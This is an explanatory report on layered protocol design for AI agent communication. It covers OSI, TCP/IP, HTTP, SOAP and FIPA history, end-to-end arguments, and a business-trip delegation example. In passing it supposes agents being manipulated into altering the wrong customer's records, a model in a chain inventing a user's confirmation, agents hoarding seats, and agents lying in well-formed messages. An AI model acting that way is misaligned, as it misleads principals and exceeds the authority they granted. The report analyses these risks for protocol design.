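# Layered protocol stacks for communication between AI agents

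## What a protocol stack is and what AI agents exchange

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as searching a database or paying for a ticket, to carry out a task for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents increasingly have to interact with software that other companies run, including other agents. To do this, both sides need a protocol, which is a set of agreed rules for the format, order and meaning of messages between programs. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) says a protocol specifies what data the parties communicate, how they structure it, and when they should send or acknowledge it. Most protocols also have rules for handling errors.

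Computer networks usually use several protocols at once, arranged in a stack of layers. Each layer does one job and uses only the service of the layer below. Designers of agent protocols have borrowed this arrangement, but their proposals differ on how many layers agents need and what each layer should do.

### One web request, down and up

When a person opens a page of train times on a laptop, the browser first looks up the site's address and opens a connection. It then writes a request in the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), the web's protocol. The request contains a line naming the page and a few lines about the browser. The browser passes this text to the laptop's software for the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which adds a short block of information, called a header, to the front. The TCP header holds numbers that identify the sending and receiving programs, since a computer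 runs many at once, and a sequence number that lets the receiving computer put the pieces of data back in order and notice if one is missing.

Next the laptop adds an Internet Protocol (IP) header with the addresses of the two machines. Finally the wireless card adds a header whose addresses matter only on the local network, where the next stop is the nearest router. This wrapping is called encapsulation. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge show a message M gaining a transport header, then a network header, then a link header. On an ordinary office network a packet can hold 1,500 bytes, and the TCP and IP headers use at least 40 of them.

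The router strips off the local header, reads the IP address, chooses the next stop and adds a new local header for that stretch. In the textbook case it reads no further into the packet, but many home routers also rewrite the program numbers in the TCP header so that several devices can share one address. At the web server the process runs in reverse. The network card removes the local header, and the IP software removes the IP header. The TCP software puts the pieces in order, acknowledges them and passes the text to the web server program, which reads the same request the browser wrote. On most of the web today, an encryption protocol called TLS sits between HTTP and TCP, so the machines along the way can read the outer addresses and little else.

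Each header is thus a message from one layer on the laptop to the same layer on the server. The committee behind the best-known layered model, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), based its definitions on this relationship. The International Organization for Standardization published the model in 1984, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Basic Reference Model of Open Systems Interconnection for Information Processing Systems* (1987) has the same text. In the model, a protocol is the set of rules between two parties in the same layer, while a service is what a layer, together with everything beneath it, offers to the layer above. Someone can swap the wireless card for a cable without changing the browser, because the service the browser depends on stays the same.

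### Seven layers and four

The OSI model has seven layers, while the Internet's protocols, usually called TCP/IP, have four. *Requirements for Internet Hosts* (Braden, 1989) describes those four layers for people writing network software.

| OSI layer | Its job | TCP/IP layer and its job |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Application | Gives programs their access to the network and to each other | Application: does the work users see, such as web pages and email |
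| 6. Presentation | Settles how the two sides encode data | No separate layer |
| 5. Session | Organises a dialogue: whose turn it is, where to resume after a break | No separate layer |
| 4. Transport | Carries data from one end system to the other at an agreed quality | Transport: carries data between programs, reliably with TCP |
| 3. Network | Finds a route across connected networks | Internet: moves packets from source to destination, without guarantees |
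| 2. Data link | Moves data over one link and detects errors | Link: connects a machine to its own local network |
| 1. Physical | Sends bits over wire, fibre or radio | Falls under the link layer, or goes unspecified |

The Internet layer deliberately offers no delivery guarantees. Braden warns that IP packets may arrive damaged, duplicated, out of order or not at all, and leaves the layers above to provide reliability where it is needed.

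Session and presentation are the OSI layers with no separate counterpart in practice. The University of Cambridge slides call them "missing" from the Internet stack and add that an application that needs their services has to supply them itself. A shop's website does session work when it remembers a basket from one page to the next using a cookie, a small label that the browser sends back with each request. Programs handle presentation when they agree to send each other data as JSON, a common text format for structured data. Agents need these services too, because something has to keep track of a task that waits overnight for a manager's approval.

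The Bureau of Indian Standards text assigns the top OSI layer services that include authenticating the intended partner, establishing "authority to communicate", and working out how to allocate costs. So the idea that a stack should deal with permission as well as delivery is at least forty years old. But the text gives each of these services only a line, and a note says that it does not discuss security.

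### Endpoints and gateways

An endpoint is a program at either end of an exchange, like the browser and the web server above. In Braden's account, the machines between the endpoints keep no record of connections and forward each packet independently. The endpoints hold all of a connection's state, so the connection survives if any machine along the route fails.

Braden calls those machines in the middle "gateways", an older word for routers. From here on, this report uses the word as people who work on agents do, to mean an intermediary that forwards agent traffic and can inspect, restrict or log it. A company might send all its agents' requests through a gateway so that a single program can block a payment to an unknown supplier. Unlike a router, which can forward traffic using only the IP address, this kind of gateway has to read the request, so someone must give it access to the decrypted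 contents.

### Three kinds of agent traffic

*Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026) gives the fullest account of what agents exchange. It is a working draft that two engineers submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the Internet's core standards. The IETF has not endorsed it. Rosenberg and Jennings sort the traffic into three classes.

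People and agents communicate over existing channels, such as chat windows, phone calls and text messages. Rosenberg and Jennings see no obvious need for new standards here. The IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a blog post of personal views, reaches much the same conclusion because each agent has its own way of talking to people. The difficulty is identifying the person. Someone who has logged in to a website is easy to recognise, but an agent that receives a text message has only a phone number, and may have to ask for a date of birth as a call-centre worker would.

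An agent uses a tool by calling defined functions, such as looking up a fare or cancelling a booking. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the main standard for these calls. Programs have called each other's functions over the web for decades, and early agents worked well enough from the same written specifications that human programmers use. Rosenberg and Jennings argue that these existing methods leave gaps once an agent acts for a particular user in another company's system. The agent then needs to know, for example, which functions the user's permission covers and which ones require the user's confirmation.

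Traffic between agents is looser. One agent gives another a task in ordinary language, and the receiving agent works out how to do it, perhaps over several hours and with questions along the way. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers this class. *LAP* (2026) describes MCP as vertical, running from an agent down to its tools, and A2A as horizontal, running between peers, and reports that working systems routinely combine the two. Rosenberg and Jennings list several ways in which one agent can bring in another, modelled on how call centres pass customers around:

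- The original agent transfers the user and drops out, either silently or after an introduction.
- It consults the other agent in private and uses the answer itself.
- It opens a three-way conversation.
- It stays in the middle and relays messages in both directions.

These choices have consequences for safety, since they determine which agents see what the user says.

The line between tools and agents is somewhat blurred. Rosenberg and Jennings point out that when one agent checks on a task it gave to another, the exchange looks much like a tool call. The more important difference is in what a user can permit. A user can allow some of the functions on a tool's fixed list and refuse the rest, but an agent is useful because it can take on tasks that nobody listed in advance. Rosenberg and Jennings leave open how a user could limit what an agent takes on.

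### A business trip

This report uses the following example throughout. A traveller tells a personal agent: "Get me to New York for a meeting on Tuesday and home on Wednesday, for no more than $1,800." The personal agent engages a travel company's agent, which engages an airline's agent for the flights and a hotel's agent for the room. The traveller is the principal and deals directly only with the personal agent.

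| Step | Information that crosses | Authority that crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller to personal agent | City, dates, budget, preferences | Arrange the trip and spend up to $1,800 |
| Personal agent to travel company's agent | Name, contact details, trip details, perhaps the conversation so far | Arrange flights and a room within the budget |
| Travel company's agent to airline's agent | Passenger's name, route, dates | Book one return flight |
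| Travel company's agent to hotel's agent | Guest's name, dates of stay | Book one room for one night |

Answers come back by the same route: prices, flight numbers, booking codes, and questions that only the traveller can settle.

Delegation means passing some of a principal's authority to an agent, which may pass part of it on. In the table, the authority shrinks at every step, as it should, but sending a message does not by itself reduce it. If the personal agent handed over the traveller's password or card number, the travel company's agent would receive far more power than the job requires.

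Every row after the first also crosses a trust boundary, a point where a message passes between parties that do not share an administrator or security rules. Rosenberg and Jennings place the user and the user's own agent on the same side of the boundary because the user normally has an account with whoever runs the agent. Within one company, an agent often calls tools through a service account, a login that belongs to the agent and lets it act for any customer. This is convenient, but an agent that makes a mistake or is manipulated can alter the wrong customer's records.

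When an agent's request crosses from one company to another, access can be arranged in two ways. The travel company may have its own contract with the airline and log in as itself, in which case the airline knows the company well but has only its word about the traveller. Or the traveller may have a frequent-flyer account and give the agent a token, a digital pass that gives limited access to the account, perhaps to view trips but not change them. The token ties the request to a customer and a stated permission, but it has to be passed safely through one or two other companies' agents.

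Sharing more information with an agent often improves its service, but can also reveal private details. Rosenberg and Jennings describe a traveller who considered flying from Philadelphia before choosing New York. An airline's agent that had the transcript could point out that Philadelphia would be cheaper that day. But the transcript might also mention why the traveller must be home by Wednesday, which the airline doesn't need to know.

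### Three safety questions

When the airline's agent receives a request from a machine, it needs to know who sent the request and for whom. The IP address shows where the packets came from, and a login can show that the travel company sent them. Neither shows that the request is for a real traveller or that the traveller agreed to it. The airline could ask the traveller to log in directly, but if that exchange passes through the travel company's agent, the agent may see personal details it has no right to see.

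A message can be well formed and still leave unclear whether it reflects what the principal wanted. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, give the example of a request for a flight to New York "next Tuesday", which any compliant agent can parse. But New York has more than one airport, and people disagree about which Tuesday is the next one. A wrong guess is a nuisance when the agent is only looking something up, but it costs money when the agent buys a ticket. The agent could ask the traveller to confirm, but in a chain of agents the "yes" has to come back through intermediaries. Rosenberg and Jennings ask how the airline's agent could know that a person gave that answer and that the model in the middle did not make it up.

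A protocol stack for agents may need to limit how much one agent can ask of another. An agent that meets an error may retry for hours, and one told to find the best fare may hold forty seats while it compares them. The limit might apply to the number of requests, their rate, or the money they commit. TCP's flow control stops a sender from overwhelming a receiver with data, but a request to hold a seat contains very little data. Forty such requests would pass through flow control and still take all the remaining seats on a small aircraft.

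### A description or a design

People use the same kind of stack diagram for two purposes, so one has to know what a given stack is meant to be before asking which layer should answer each question.

A stack can describe existing protocols or set out a design for others to follow. The four TCP/IP layers are mostly descriptive, since the protocols were already running when Braden listed them, although the document also tells software writers what they must implement. OSI falls somewhere between. The Bureau of Indian Standards text says it is not an implementation specification or a basis for judging real systems. ITU (1994), the International Telecommunication Union's page for the later joint edition, presents the model as a common basis for coordinating standards and putting existing ones in perspective. But the coordination was meant to produce new protocols that fitted the layers. The drafters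 conceded in a note that it may be difficult to prove any particular layering the best possible.

Most stacks for agents are designs. Fleming and colleagues treat HTTP as layer 7 and propose two layers above it, one for the form of agents' messages and one for their meaning. *Agent-OSI* (2026) proposes six layers on top of TCP/IP but says they are not strictly encapsulated, so a layer does not always wrap the message from the layer above in its own header. Rosenberg and Jennings draw agents as another layer above HTTP, but put a question mark in the caption.

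The two uses call for different evidence. One can check the claim that authentication happens in the application layer by examining running systems. For the claim that agents need a ninth layer to settle meaning, running systems can show at most that nothing settles meaning now or that applications do it badly. Neither those systems nor the diagram can show whether a separate layer would do it better, or whether rival companies would adopt one.

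## How TCP/IP, OSI and the web became standards or failed to

People who propose new layers for agents often cite TCP/IP or HTTP as a precedent. The SOAP standards for web services and the languages researchers designed for software agents in the 1990s were less successful but are at least as relevant. Both the successful and unsuccessful standards used layers, so layering alone cannot explain why some succeeded. Price, timing and the number of existing users seem to have mattered more.

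### OSI against TCP/IP

In the 1970s engineers agreed that computer networks should send data in packets, but not on how the packets should travel. In one design, each packet (a "datagram") travels independently. In the other, the network first sets up a path between the two computers (a "virtual circuit"), much as a telephone exchange does. The historian Andrew Russell recounts in *OSI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013) that IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies favoured virtual circuits, which resembled their existing business. In 1975 an international group of researchers proposed a datagram standard to the telephone companies' standards body, which rejected it as risky and untested. The group's chairman, Vint Cerf, resigned and joined ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he and Bob Kahn directed a small community of contractors in developing TCP/IP.

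Many of Cerf's former colleagues went into OSI instead. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set up a committee in 1977 under Charles Bachman, an American database expert, who wanted to define the layers before writing protocols for them. Hubert Zimmermann, a French member, described the seven-layer model in a 1980 paper. The layers also let different committees work on different parts. Every proposal had to pass through four stages, from working draft to international standard. The first full meeting was in 1978, and the model became a standard only in 1984. The committees never settled the quarrel over datagrams and circuits, and they put both into OSI as options, which made it larger and more complicated.

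Nearly all governments supported OSI. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), they opposed the Internet protocols, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. In 1985 the US National Research Council advised even the Defense Department to move to OSI, and in 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy only OSI-compliant computers after August 1990. But in 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI advocate, received a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?", and by the mid-1990s TCP/IP had beaten OSI.

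Russell blames OSI's failure on its openness. Anyone with an interest could take part, including companies that gained from delay, and hundreds of engineers argued over points as small as "will comply" versus "should comply". He also notes that manufacturers had to buy OSI standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time, while anyone could implement TCP/IP for free. ARPA had paid researchers at Berkeley to build it into Unix, a popular operating system.

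Noel Chiappa, a network engineer who lived through these events, thinks this history is accurate but dwells too much on committees. In a mailing-list reply, *OSI* (Chiappa, 2013), he points to TCP/IP's head start, which mattered because people join the network on which they can reach the most other people. The two explanations are compatible, since the longer the committees took, the more users the Internet could add.

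Official orders to adopt a protocol had mixed results. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on the ARPANET, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. ARPA controlled the network and had working software. The Commerce Department could tell agencies what to buy, but it could not give them an existing network of OSI users.

The IETF's motto is "rough consensus and running code". Under its rules in the 1990s, a specification could advance past the first stage only once two independent teams had built versions that worked together. Building first also affected the layers themselves. David Clark, one of the Internet's main architects, explains in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988) that the original proposal did not separate TCP from IP. The designers split them after repeated rounds of implementation and testing. The OSI committee,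 by contrast, defined its layers before it had the protocols.

In 1992 the Internet was running short of addresses, and some of its leaders suggested borrowing a protocol from OSI. Russell says the IETF's engineers threw those leaders out for heresy. Dave Crocker, who sat on the IETF's steering group that year, calls this a gross mischaracterisation. Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, says the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of winning, and people were angry because a board picked it before the community had finished comparing the candidates. If he is right, the revolt was about who gets to decide and had little to do with the quality of OSI's technology.

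### Accountability came last

Clark lists the goals of the Internet's design below the basic one of connecting existing networks. In order of importance, they were to:

1. keep communication going when networks or routers fail
2. support several types of service
3. work over many kinds of network
4. let different organisations manage their own parts
5. be cost effective
6. make it easy to attach a computer
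7. account for the resources that people use.

Clark says that putting the goals in a different order would have produced an entirely different network. The military paid for this one, and in wartime getting a message through matters more than knowing whom to bill. He adds that a network built mainly for commerce would move each of these two goals to the opposite end of the list.

Security is missing altogether. In a 2013 commentary, Clark finds it odd that the word never came up. When he drew up requirements for a new architecture in about 2008, he put security first.

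When an airline's agent receives a booking from a stranger's agent, it can try again if the connection drops, but it needs to know who will pay for the seat. TCP/IP is therefore a good precedent for surviving failures but a rather poor one for establishing who authorised a purchase.

### HTTP grew by trial and error

The first version of HTTP was very simple. MDN's *Evolution of HTTP* describes a 1991 request as a single line, the word GET followed by the path to a page, and the response as the page itself. There were no headers or error codes, and the server kept no state between requests.

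Over the next four years, browser and server developers added features and waited to see which ones caught on, so their products often failed to work together. The document defining HTTP/1.0, published in 1996, mostly described existing practice. The first proper standard, HTTP/1.1, followed in January 1997.

Netscape, which made the leading browser, added cookies to HTTP's headers in this period so that sites could remember visitors. Cookies were in wide use before the IETF published its first standard for them in February 1997. A revision took until October 2000, partly because advertisers could use cookies to follow people from one site to another. For security, Netscape put a separate encrypted layer called SSL, the ancestor of TLS, between HTTP and TCP at the end of 1994. This shows a benefit of layers, because HTTP's requests and responses could stay as they were.

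Fleming and colleagues, who propose two new layers for agents, argue that HTTP needed two decades of improvised additions to get what it lacked. They believe agents are now at the same point, so designers should define the missing layers at once. HTTP's history does not fully support that conclusion, because HTTP became the most successful protocol of its generation by improvising. Nobody in 1991 knew that the web would need shopping baskets, and a committee that tried to plan for them might have guessed wrong. The argument is more persuasive for security and privacy, where the need was easier to foresee and the late fixes were painful.

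### The hourglass and ossification

Engineers often draw the Internet as an hourglass, with many applications at the top, many kinds of network at the bottom, and IP as the narrow waist. Tschofenig (2012), in *The New Waist of the Hourglass*, explains that new kinds of link can be added at the bottom without changing IP, while email, messaging and voice calls all run on top. If 20 applications each had to work directly with 10 kinds of network, someone would have to write 200 adaptations. With a common layer, each application and each network needs only one, for a total of 30.

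By 2010 the Internet's narrow waist seemed to be moving up from IP to HTTP. *HTTP as the Narrow Waist of the Future Internet* (Popa, Ghodsi and Stoica, 2010) argues that HTTP had become the usual way to launch a new service, and that designers with ideas for a better Internet should consider building them on HTTP rather than IP. Leszczyński (2012), summarising this work in a lecture, gives the practical reasons that HTTP already had caches and other intermediaries all over the world and could get through corporate firewalls.

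Firewalls also make this success look less voluntary. They block unfamiliar traffic, and home and office routers rewrite addresses and port numbers. In a keynote, the computer scientist Pamela Zave (2011) pointed out that an application these machines aren't set up to handle is unlikely to work, so only applications built on HTTP work reliably. Engineers call it ossification when so much equipment depends on a protocol's details that nobody can change the protocol without changing the equipment too.

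Clark recalls that in the mid-1970s someone proposed variable-length IP addresses, which would have served the Internet much better in the long run. The designers rejected them because routers of the day could not read them fast enough. The fixed length they chose allows about 4.3 billion addresses. In 1996 the IETF defined IPv6, a replacement with longer addresses, but Russell reports that it carried only about 1% of Internet traffic in 2013. Its share has grown a lot since then, but the old version is still in use thirty years after IPv6 was defined.

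HTTP has been easier to change. MDN reports that HTTP/2 became a standard in 2015 and reached a peak of 46.9% of websites in January 2022, probably because it needed only a recent browser and an up-to-date server. Website owners did not have to rewrite anything. HTTP/3 replaces TCP with QUIC, a newer transport protocol. Even so, QUIC's designers ran it over UDP, a simple protocol from 1980, because existing equipment would let UDP through. Popa, Wendell and Ghodsi (2012) argue in *HTTP* that a waist at HTTP can evolve. These upgrades support that claim, at least for changes that affect only the two ends.

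Gateways could ossify agent protocols in the same way. A company may sensibly set its gateway to reject any message with a field it does not recognise. But if thousands of companies do this, a new field, such as proof of the traveller's consent, will fail until they all update their gateways.

### SOAP and the 783 pages

Around 2000, large software companies set out to let business programs call each other over the web. Their basic format, SOAP, wraps each message in an envelope written in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data. The envelope has a body for the request and a header for things such as routing and security. A family of further standards, called WS-* because most of their names began with "WS-", added functions through the header.

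Tim Bray, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, called the stack "bloated, opaque, and insanely complex" in Bray (2004), *WS Oppo*. Three days later he used a computer to count its pages. The total in Bray (2004), *WS Research*, including additions he found in October, was 783 pages across 33 documents, with 230 pages on security. Bray admitted that this was less than the "thousands of pages" critics had complained about, though one reader told him he had missed another 569 pages. He was more worried that some documents listed earlier ones they had made obsolete, and he wondered when it would be safe to start building.

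Microsoft's *WS-\* Specifications* responded that developers did not have to use every specification. A developer who needed to secure individual messages could use the security standard without the rest. This is the usual promise of modular design, and it was partly true. In *RESTful Web Services vs. “Big” Web Services*, Pautasso, Zimmermann and Leymann (2008) found from their own projects that good tools hid most of the complexity, and that developers could build services that worked together without studying the specifications.

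But good tools were not available to everyone, so the more complete design was harder to adopt, as OSI had been. Tilkov (2006), in *mnot on WS-*, quotes a former chairman of one of the standards groups, who challenged supporters to show him full, free and interoperable versions in Python, Perl, Ruby and PHP, the languages people were using to write much of the web.

The alternative was to use HTTP as it stood. In this style, known as REST, each thing a program can work with has its own web address, and HTTP's existing commands read, change or delete it. A programmer could try out such a service in an ordinary browser. MDN says that these interfaces became very common in the 2010s, but that every website designed its own, so a program written for one airline would not work with another.

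The two camps also disagreed about the role of HTTP. REST treats it as the application protocol, while SOAP treats it as one of several ways to carry a message. Independence from HTTP was meant to be one of SOAP's main attractions, yet Pautasso and colleagues report that in 2008 HTTP was still the only standardised way to carry SOAP. Software vendors had added their own alternatives. Most users probably accepted extra complexity to support alternatives to HTTP that they never used.

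Using HTTP only as a carrier also hides what each message does from general-purpose HTTP software. Nottingham, in draft IETF guidance on building applications with HTTP, describes the simplest approach, sending everything to a single address, as tunnelling through the protocol. An intermediary would receive the same command whether an agent was checking a fare or buying the ticket, and could distinguish the two only if someone had programmed it to read the contents.

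SOAP's designers were addressing a real problem, however. Encryption on a web connection protects a message only until the next program decrypts it. WS-* could attach protection to the message itself, so that it lasted across several intermediaries and even a change of transport. A traveller's request that passes through a travel company on its way to an airline needs this kind of protection. Pautasso and colleagues conclude that REST suits simple integration and WS-* suits businesses with more demanding requirements, and they warn that developers have to build their own solutions where REST offers no option. The market rejected WS-* as a package, which is little evidence of whether its security functions were worth having.

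### KQML and FIPA-ACL

Researchers were designing languages for software agents well before language models existed. The best known are KQML, from the early 1990s, and FIPA-ACL, from a standards group called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. In FIPA's notation, the travel company's agent might have asked the airline's agent for a flight like this:

```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name travel-company)
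  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name airline))
  :content "((action (agent-identifier :name airline)
              (book-flight :to NYC :date 20261208)))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology air-travel
  :conversation-id trip-17)
```

The first word comes from speech act theory, which the philosopher John Searle set out in 1969. The theory holds that people do things by speaking, such as requesting, promising, refusing or informing. FIPA gave each kind of act a fixed name, so a program could distinguish a request, which it should agree to or refuse, from a proposal before it looked at the content. The `:language` field names the formal language of the content, in this case a kind of logic.

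The `:ontology` field contains only the name of the vocabulary that defines terms such as `book-flight`. If the airline's agent doesn't have the `air-travel` vocabulary, or has a version in which NYC is not a valid destination, the message gives the agents no way to resolve the mismatch.

Fleming and colleagues blame FIPA's failure on this gap and on the burden of its formal languages. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, put more weight on the effort required. Experts had to write the vocabularies by hand and keep them up to date, and the resulting systems were brittle and fitted badly with the web interfaces everyone else was using.

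These explanations overlap but imply different remedies. If FIPA failed because agents could not reconcile their vocabularies, a new protocol should include a way to do so. If it failed because shared vocabularies took too much work to maintain, adding more mechanisms to support them could repeat the mistake. Neither group offers adoption figures that would show which explanation is right, but SOAP's history makes the second look at least as likely.

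FIPA had another weakness that matters for safety. It defined speech acts by what agents believe and intend, so an agent was supposed to send an `inform` message only if it believed the content. The receiver had no way to check this, so a malicious agent could lie in a correctly formed message.

### How far the comparison holds

Some of the old conditions clearly apply to agent protocols. A protocol is worth more when more people use it, so an early lead can beat a better design. Free software spreads faster than written specifications. Powerful companies still have businesses to protect, as IBM did when, one OSI delegate recalled, it played the quarrelling committees "like a violin".

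The US government paid for TCP/IP over many years, and Russell thinks this sheltered its designers from commercial and international politics. Agent protocols today are funded mostly by companies that sell AI and computing services. Anthropic started MCP and Google started A2A. Both protocols are free to implement, so price is unlikely to decide between them and their rivals, though it helped decide between TCP/IP and OSI. But both sponsors have products to sell, so neither is neutral.

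TCP/IP spread because it joined networks that could not otherwise exchange data. Two agents can already reach each other over HTTP, so a new layer above HTTP has to offer a more modest benefit, such as fewer misunderstandings or better proof of who authorised a request. Companies may decide they do not need it.

The OSI model took six years to get from the first full meeting to a standard. By 2026, Yuan and colleagues were comparing 18 agent protocols, most only a year or two old, and developers may replace the model inside an agent several times before a committee finishes one document. This pace favours standards that cover little and assume nothing about how an agent works inside. Early choices could also be less permanent, because an agent that can write code can help its owners move from one protocol to another. Firewall rules, contracts and security reviews would probably take longer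 to change.

The biggest difference is that agents can interpret text that nobody specified exactly. A 1990s program written to read a field called `date` would fail if it received `departure_day`. An agent based on a language model will usually work out what the sender meant, and can often read the instructions for an unfamiliar interface and use it immediately. The 200 adaptations in the hourglass example would therefore require much less work, which weakens the case for a single common format.

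That tolerance helps with descriptions of a trip but is dangerous for permissions. An airline should not have to decide whether "around $1,800" allows it to charge $1,950. Agents could reasonably use ordinary language for much of the conversation and exact, checkable formats for identity, authority and money.

Flexible interpretation can also hide mistakes. Clark writes that the Internet's engineers made the protocols so good at recovering from failures that the protocols also recovered from programming errors. The errors stayed in place, and the only sign was poor performance. An agent that always finds a plausible reading of a faulty message could hide errors in the same way, and they might go unnoticed until, for example, it books a flight to the wrong airport.

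## How to decide which layer a function belongs in

Suppose the travel company's agent needs to know whether a hotel received its request. TCP, a gateway or the agent itself could each do some checking, and a stack diagram doesn't show which of them should. The best-known guidance comes from Saltzer, Reed and Clark's *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). They complained that layered protocols had become fashionable without clear criteria for assigning functions to layers.

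The end-to-end argument is that some functions need knowledge that only the applications at the two ends have, so a network cannot provide them completely. An incomplete version in the network may still improve performance.

### Careful file transfer

The paper's main example is a program that copies a file from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B. The file can come to harm at several points:

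- A's disk may return wrong data, even though the file was correct when A stored it.
- Software on either computer may make a mistake while copying the data.
- A processor or memory chip may have a brief fault during the copying.
- The network may lose, alter or duplicate a packet.
- Either computer may crash partway through.

A perfect network would prevent only its own errors, so the program would still have to guard against the rest. Saltzer and colleagues propose one check at the end. A stores the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. After the transfer, B reads the file back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. If the two checksums differ, A starts again. This check catches damage from any of the causes on the list. Once the program has this check, a more reliable network reduces retries but doesn't affect whether the final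 copy is correct.

Checking data on each link does not protect it as well as an end-to-end check. On one network at MIT, the routers verified a checksum on every hop, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a router. One router began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes as it copied data within its memory. Programmers had assumed that the network was reliable, and the owners of some damaged operating-system files had to correct them by hand from old printouts. *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (Jones, 2015) describes a similar failure at Twitter. A switch was corrupting packets, and because switches recalculate the link checksum, damaged packets could leave with a valid one. Corrupt data reached a cache, so the errors continued after engineers replaced the switch, until they cleared the cache.

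### Why partial checks can still pay

If a network loses each message with probability *p*, a file of *n* messages arrives complete with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Saltzer and colleagues consider a network that loses one message in 100. A file of 100 messages arrives complete 37% of the time. If the program checks only at the end, it has to send a file of 1,000 messages about 23,000 times on average before the whole file arrives. If a lower layer resends each lost message, the same file takes about 1,010 message transmissions in total. The lower layer does not have to be perfect, because the final check catches whatever it misses.

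Putting a function in a lower layer can also harm applications that don't need it, because many applications share that layer. In a phone call over the Internet, resending a lost packet delays all the packets behind it. The listener would rather hear a short gap and ask the speaker to repeat the sentence. Someone listening to a recorded message can't ask for a repeat, and a short delay doesn't matter, so resending is worthwhile. The right choice depends on how people use the application, even when both applications send packets of speech.

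Most programs do not follow the end-to-end argument strictly. They leave error checking to TCP, which finishes before the file reaches the disk. Moors (2002) explains in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* that programmers trust their own machines to store data correctly and worry mainly about the network. Relying on TCP for reliable transfer therefore depends on a judgement about trust, which the 1984 paper left mostly implicit.

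### The cost of layers

*Some Internet Architectural Guidelines and Philosophy* (Bush and Meyer, 2002) has a section called "Layering Considered Harmful". Bush and Meyer accept that layers help people organise a design, but say that layers also hide information from each other, may duplicate work such as error recovery, and force engineers to optimise each layer separately. They report that network operators saved money by removing layers between IP and the optical fibre.

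Duplicated work could be a particular nuisance for agents. If three layers each independently try a failing request up to three times, one request can become 27.

The rule that a layer must never inspect another layer's data has less authority than its reputation suggests. Brian Carpenter edited the IETF's 1996 statement of the Internet's architectural principles. In the IETF mailing-list thread *Layer violations considered harmful?*, he recalls deliberately leaving "layer violation" out of the statement after a colleague told him that practical decisions might have to violate the theory. A gateway that reads agents' messages is therefore not wrong just because it crosses layers, but its owner still has to show that the benefit is worth the complexity.

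### Endpoints that do not trust each other

Both computers in the file transfer are working to get the file delivered. Blumenthal and Clark (2001), however, point out in *Rethinking the design of the Internet* that many people on the Internet communicate with parties they do not trust, and some receive messages they never wanted. Even the software on a user's own computer may be a "double agent" that reports to advertisers.

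One response was to add more functions inside the network, between the endpoints. Earlier proposals for such functions were meant to help applications, but Blumenthal and Clark judged that new ones were as likely to block applications as to help them. Examples include firewalls and the filters employers use to stop staff playing games, though encryption can hide traffic from both. Labels are a possible compromise. California law at the time required unsolicited advertising emails to have "ADV:" at the start of the subject line, so a mail server could filter them without interpreting the text. This works only if advertisers label their emails honestly.

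Blumenthal and Clark do not reject the end-to-end argument. They distinguish machines that are "in" the network, such as routers, from servers attached to it. A failed router can disrupt every application, but a failed mail server affects only email. By this standard, a company's agent gateway is an attached server, and its errors mainly harm the company's own agents.

A decade later Clark and Blumenthal (2011), in *The end-to-end argument and application design*, went further and proposed replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust", meaning that a function belongs wherever someone can be trusted to perform it properly. The principals should decide whom to trust. A spam filter on a distant server is effectively part of the user's end if the user chose it. When a hotel's wireless network silently redirects a guest's outgoing email to its own server, the guest has not chosen that server, even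 if the hotel means to be helpful.

Operators' motivation matters as well as their competence. Ordinary email has no end-to-end confirmation of delivery, and it works because mail server operators take care at each step. Clark and Blumenthal describe a volunteer in Africa whose only available mail server kept losing messages. Its users began numbering their emails in the subject line and acknowledging the numbers by reply. They made this end-to-end check by hand because the provider had little reason to improve and they could not switch to another.

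### The placement test

These arguments give a designer four questions to ask about any layer that might perform a function:

1. Does this layer have the information to do the job completely?
2. If not, is a partial version worth its cost?
3. Who bears that cost?
4. Is the party doing the job trusted and motivated to do it?

The answers can conflict. A layer with complete information but an untrustworthy operator should not have sole charge of a function. A trusted layer with incomplete information can help if another layer completes the function.

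Detecting a lost message is a good test case because it doesn't involve safety policy. The travel company's agent asks the hotel's agent for a room on Tuesday night, and the request may get lost on the way.

| | TCP | Travel company's gateway | The two agents' booking software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete information? | No. It knows that data reached the hotel's computer | No. It knows that it forwarded the request and whether a reply came back | Yes. The hotel's software knows whether it booked the room and can report it |
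| Partial version worth its cost? | Yes. It quickly resends lost data | Perhaps, as one log for all the company's agents | Not applicable |
| Who pays? | Every application that uses TCP, though a phone call can use UDP | The travel company | The two companies that want the booking |
| Trusted and motivated? | Yes. Each company runs its own copy | By the travel company, but the hotel has no reason to rely on it | Yes. The hotel wants the sale |

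The booking software should therefore have the final responsibility, with TCP as a useful aid. The acknowledgement it needs is a booking code from the hotel. The ARPANET used to send a notice each time it delivered a message, but Saltzer and colleagues say these notices were of little help to applications because they didn't show whether the other computer had acted on the message.

If no code arrives, the travel company's agent cannot tell whether the request or the reply was lost, and sending the request again might book a second room. TCP discards duplicates that it creates itself, but it treats a retry by the application as a new message. The booking software should therefore attach the same reference number to every attempt so that the hotel can recognise a repeat. Ordinary software should supply the number rather than a language model, which may word its second attempt differently.

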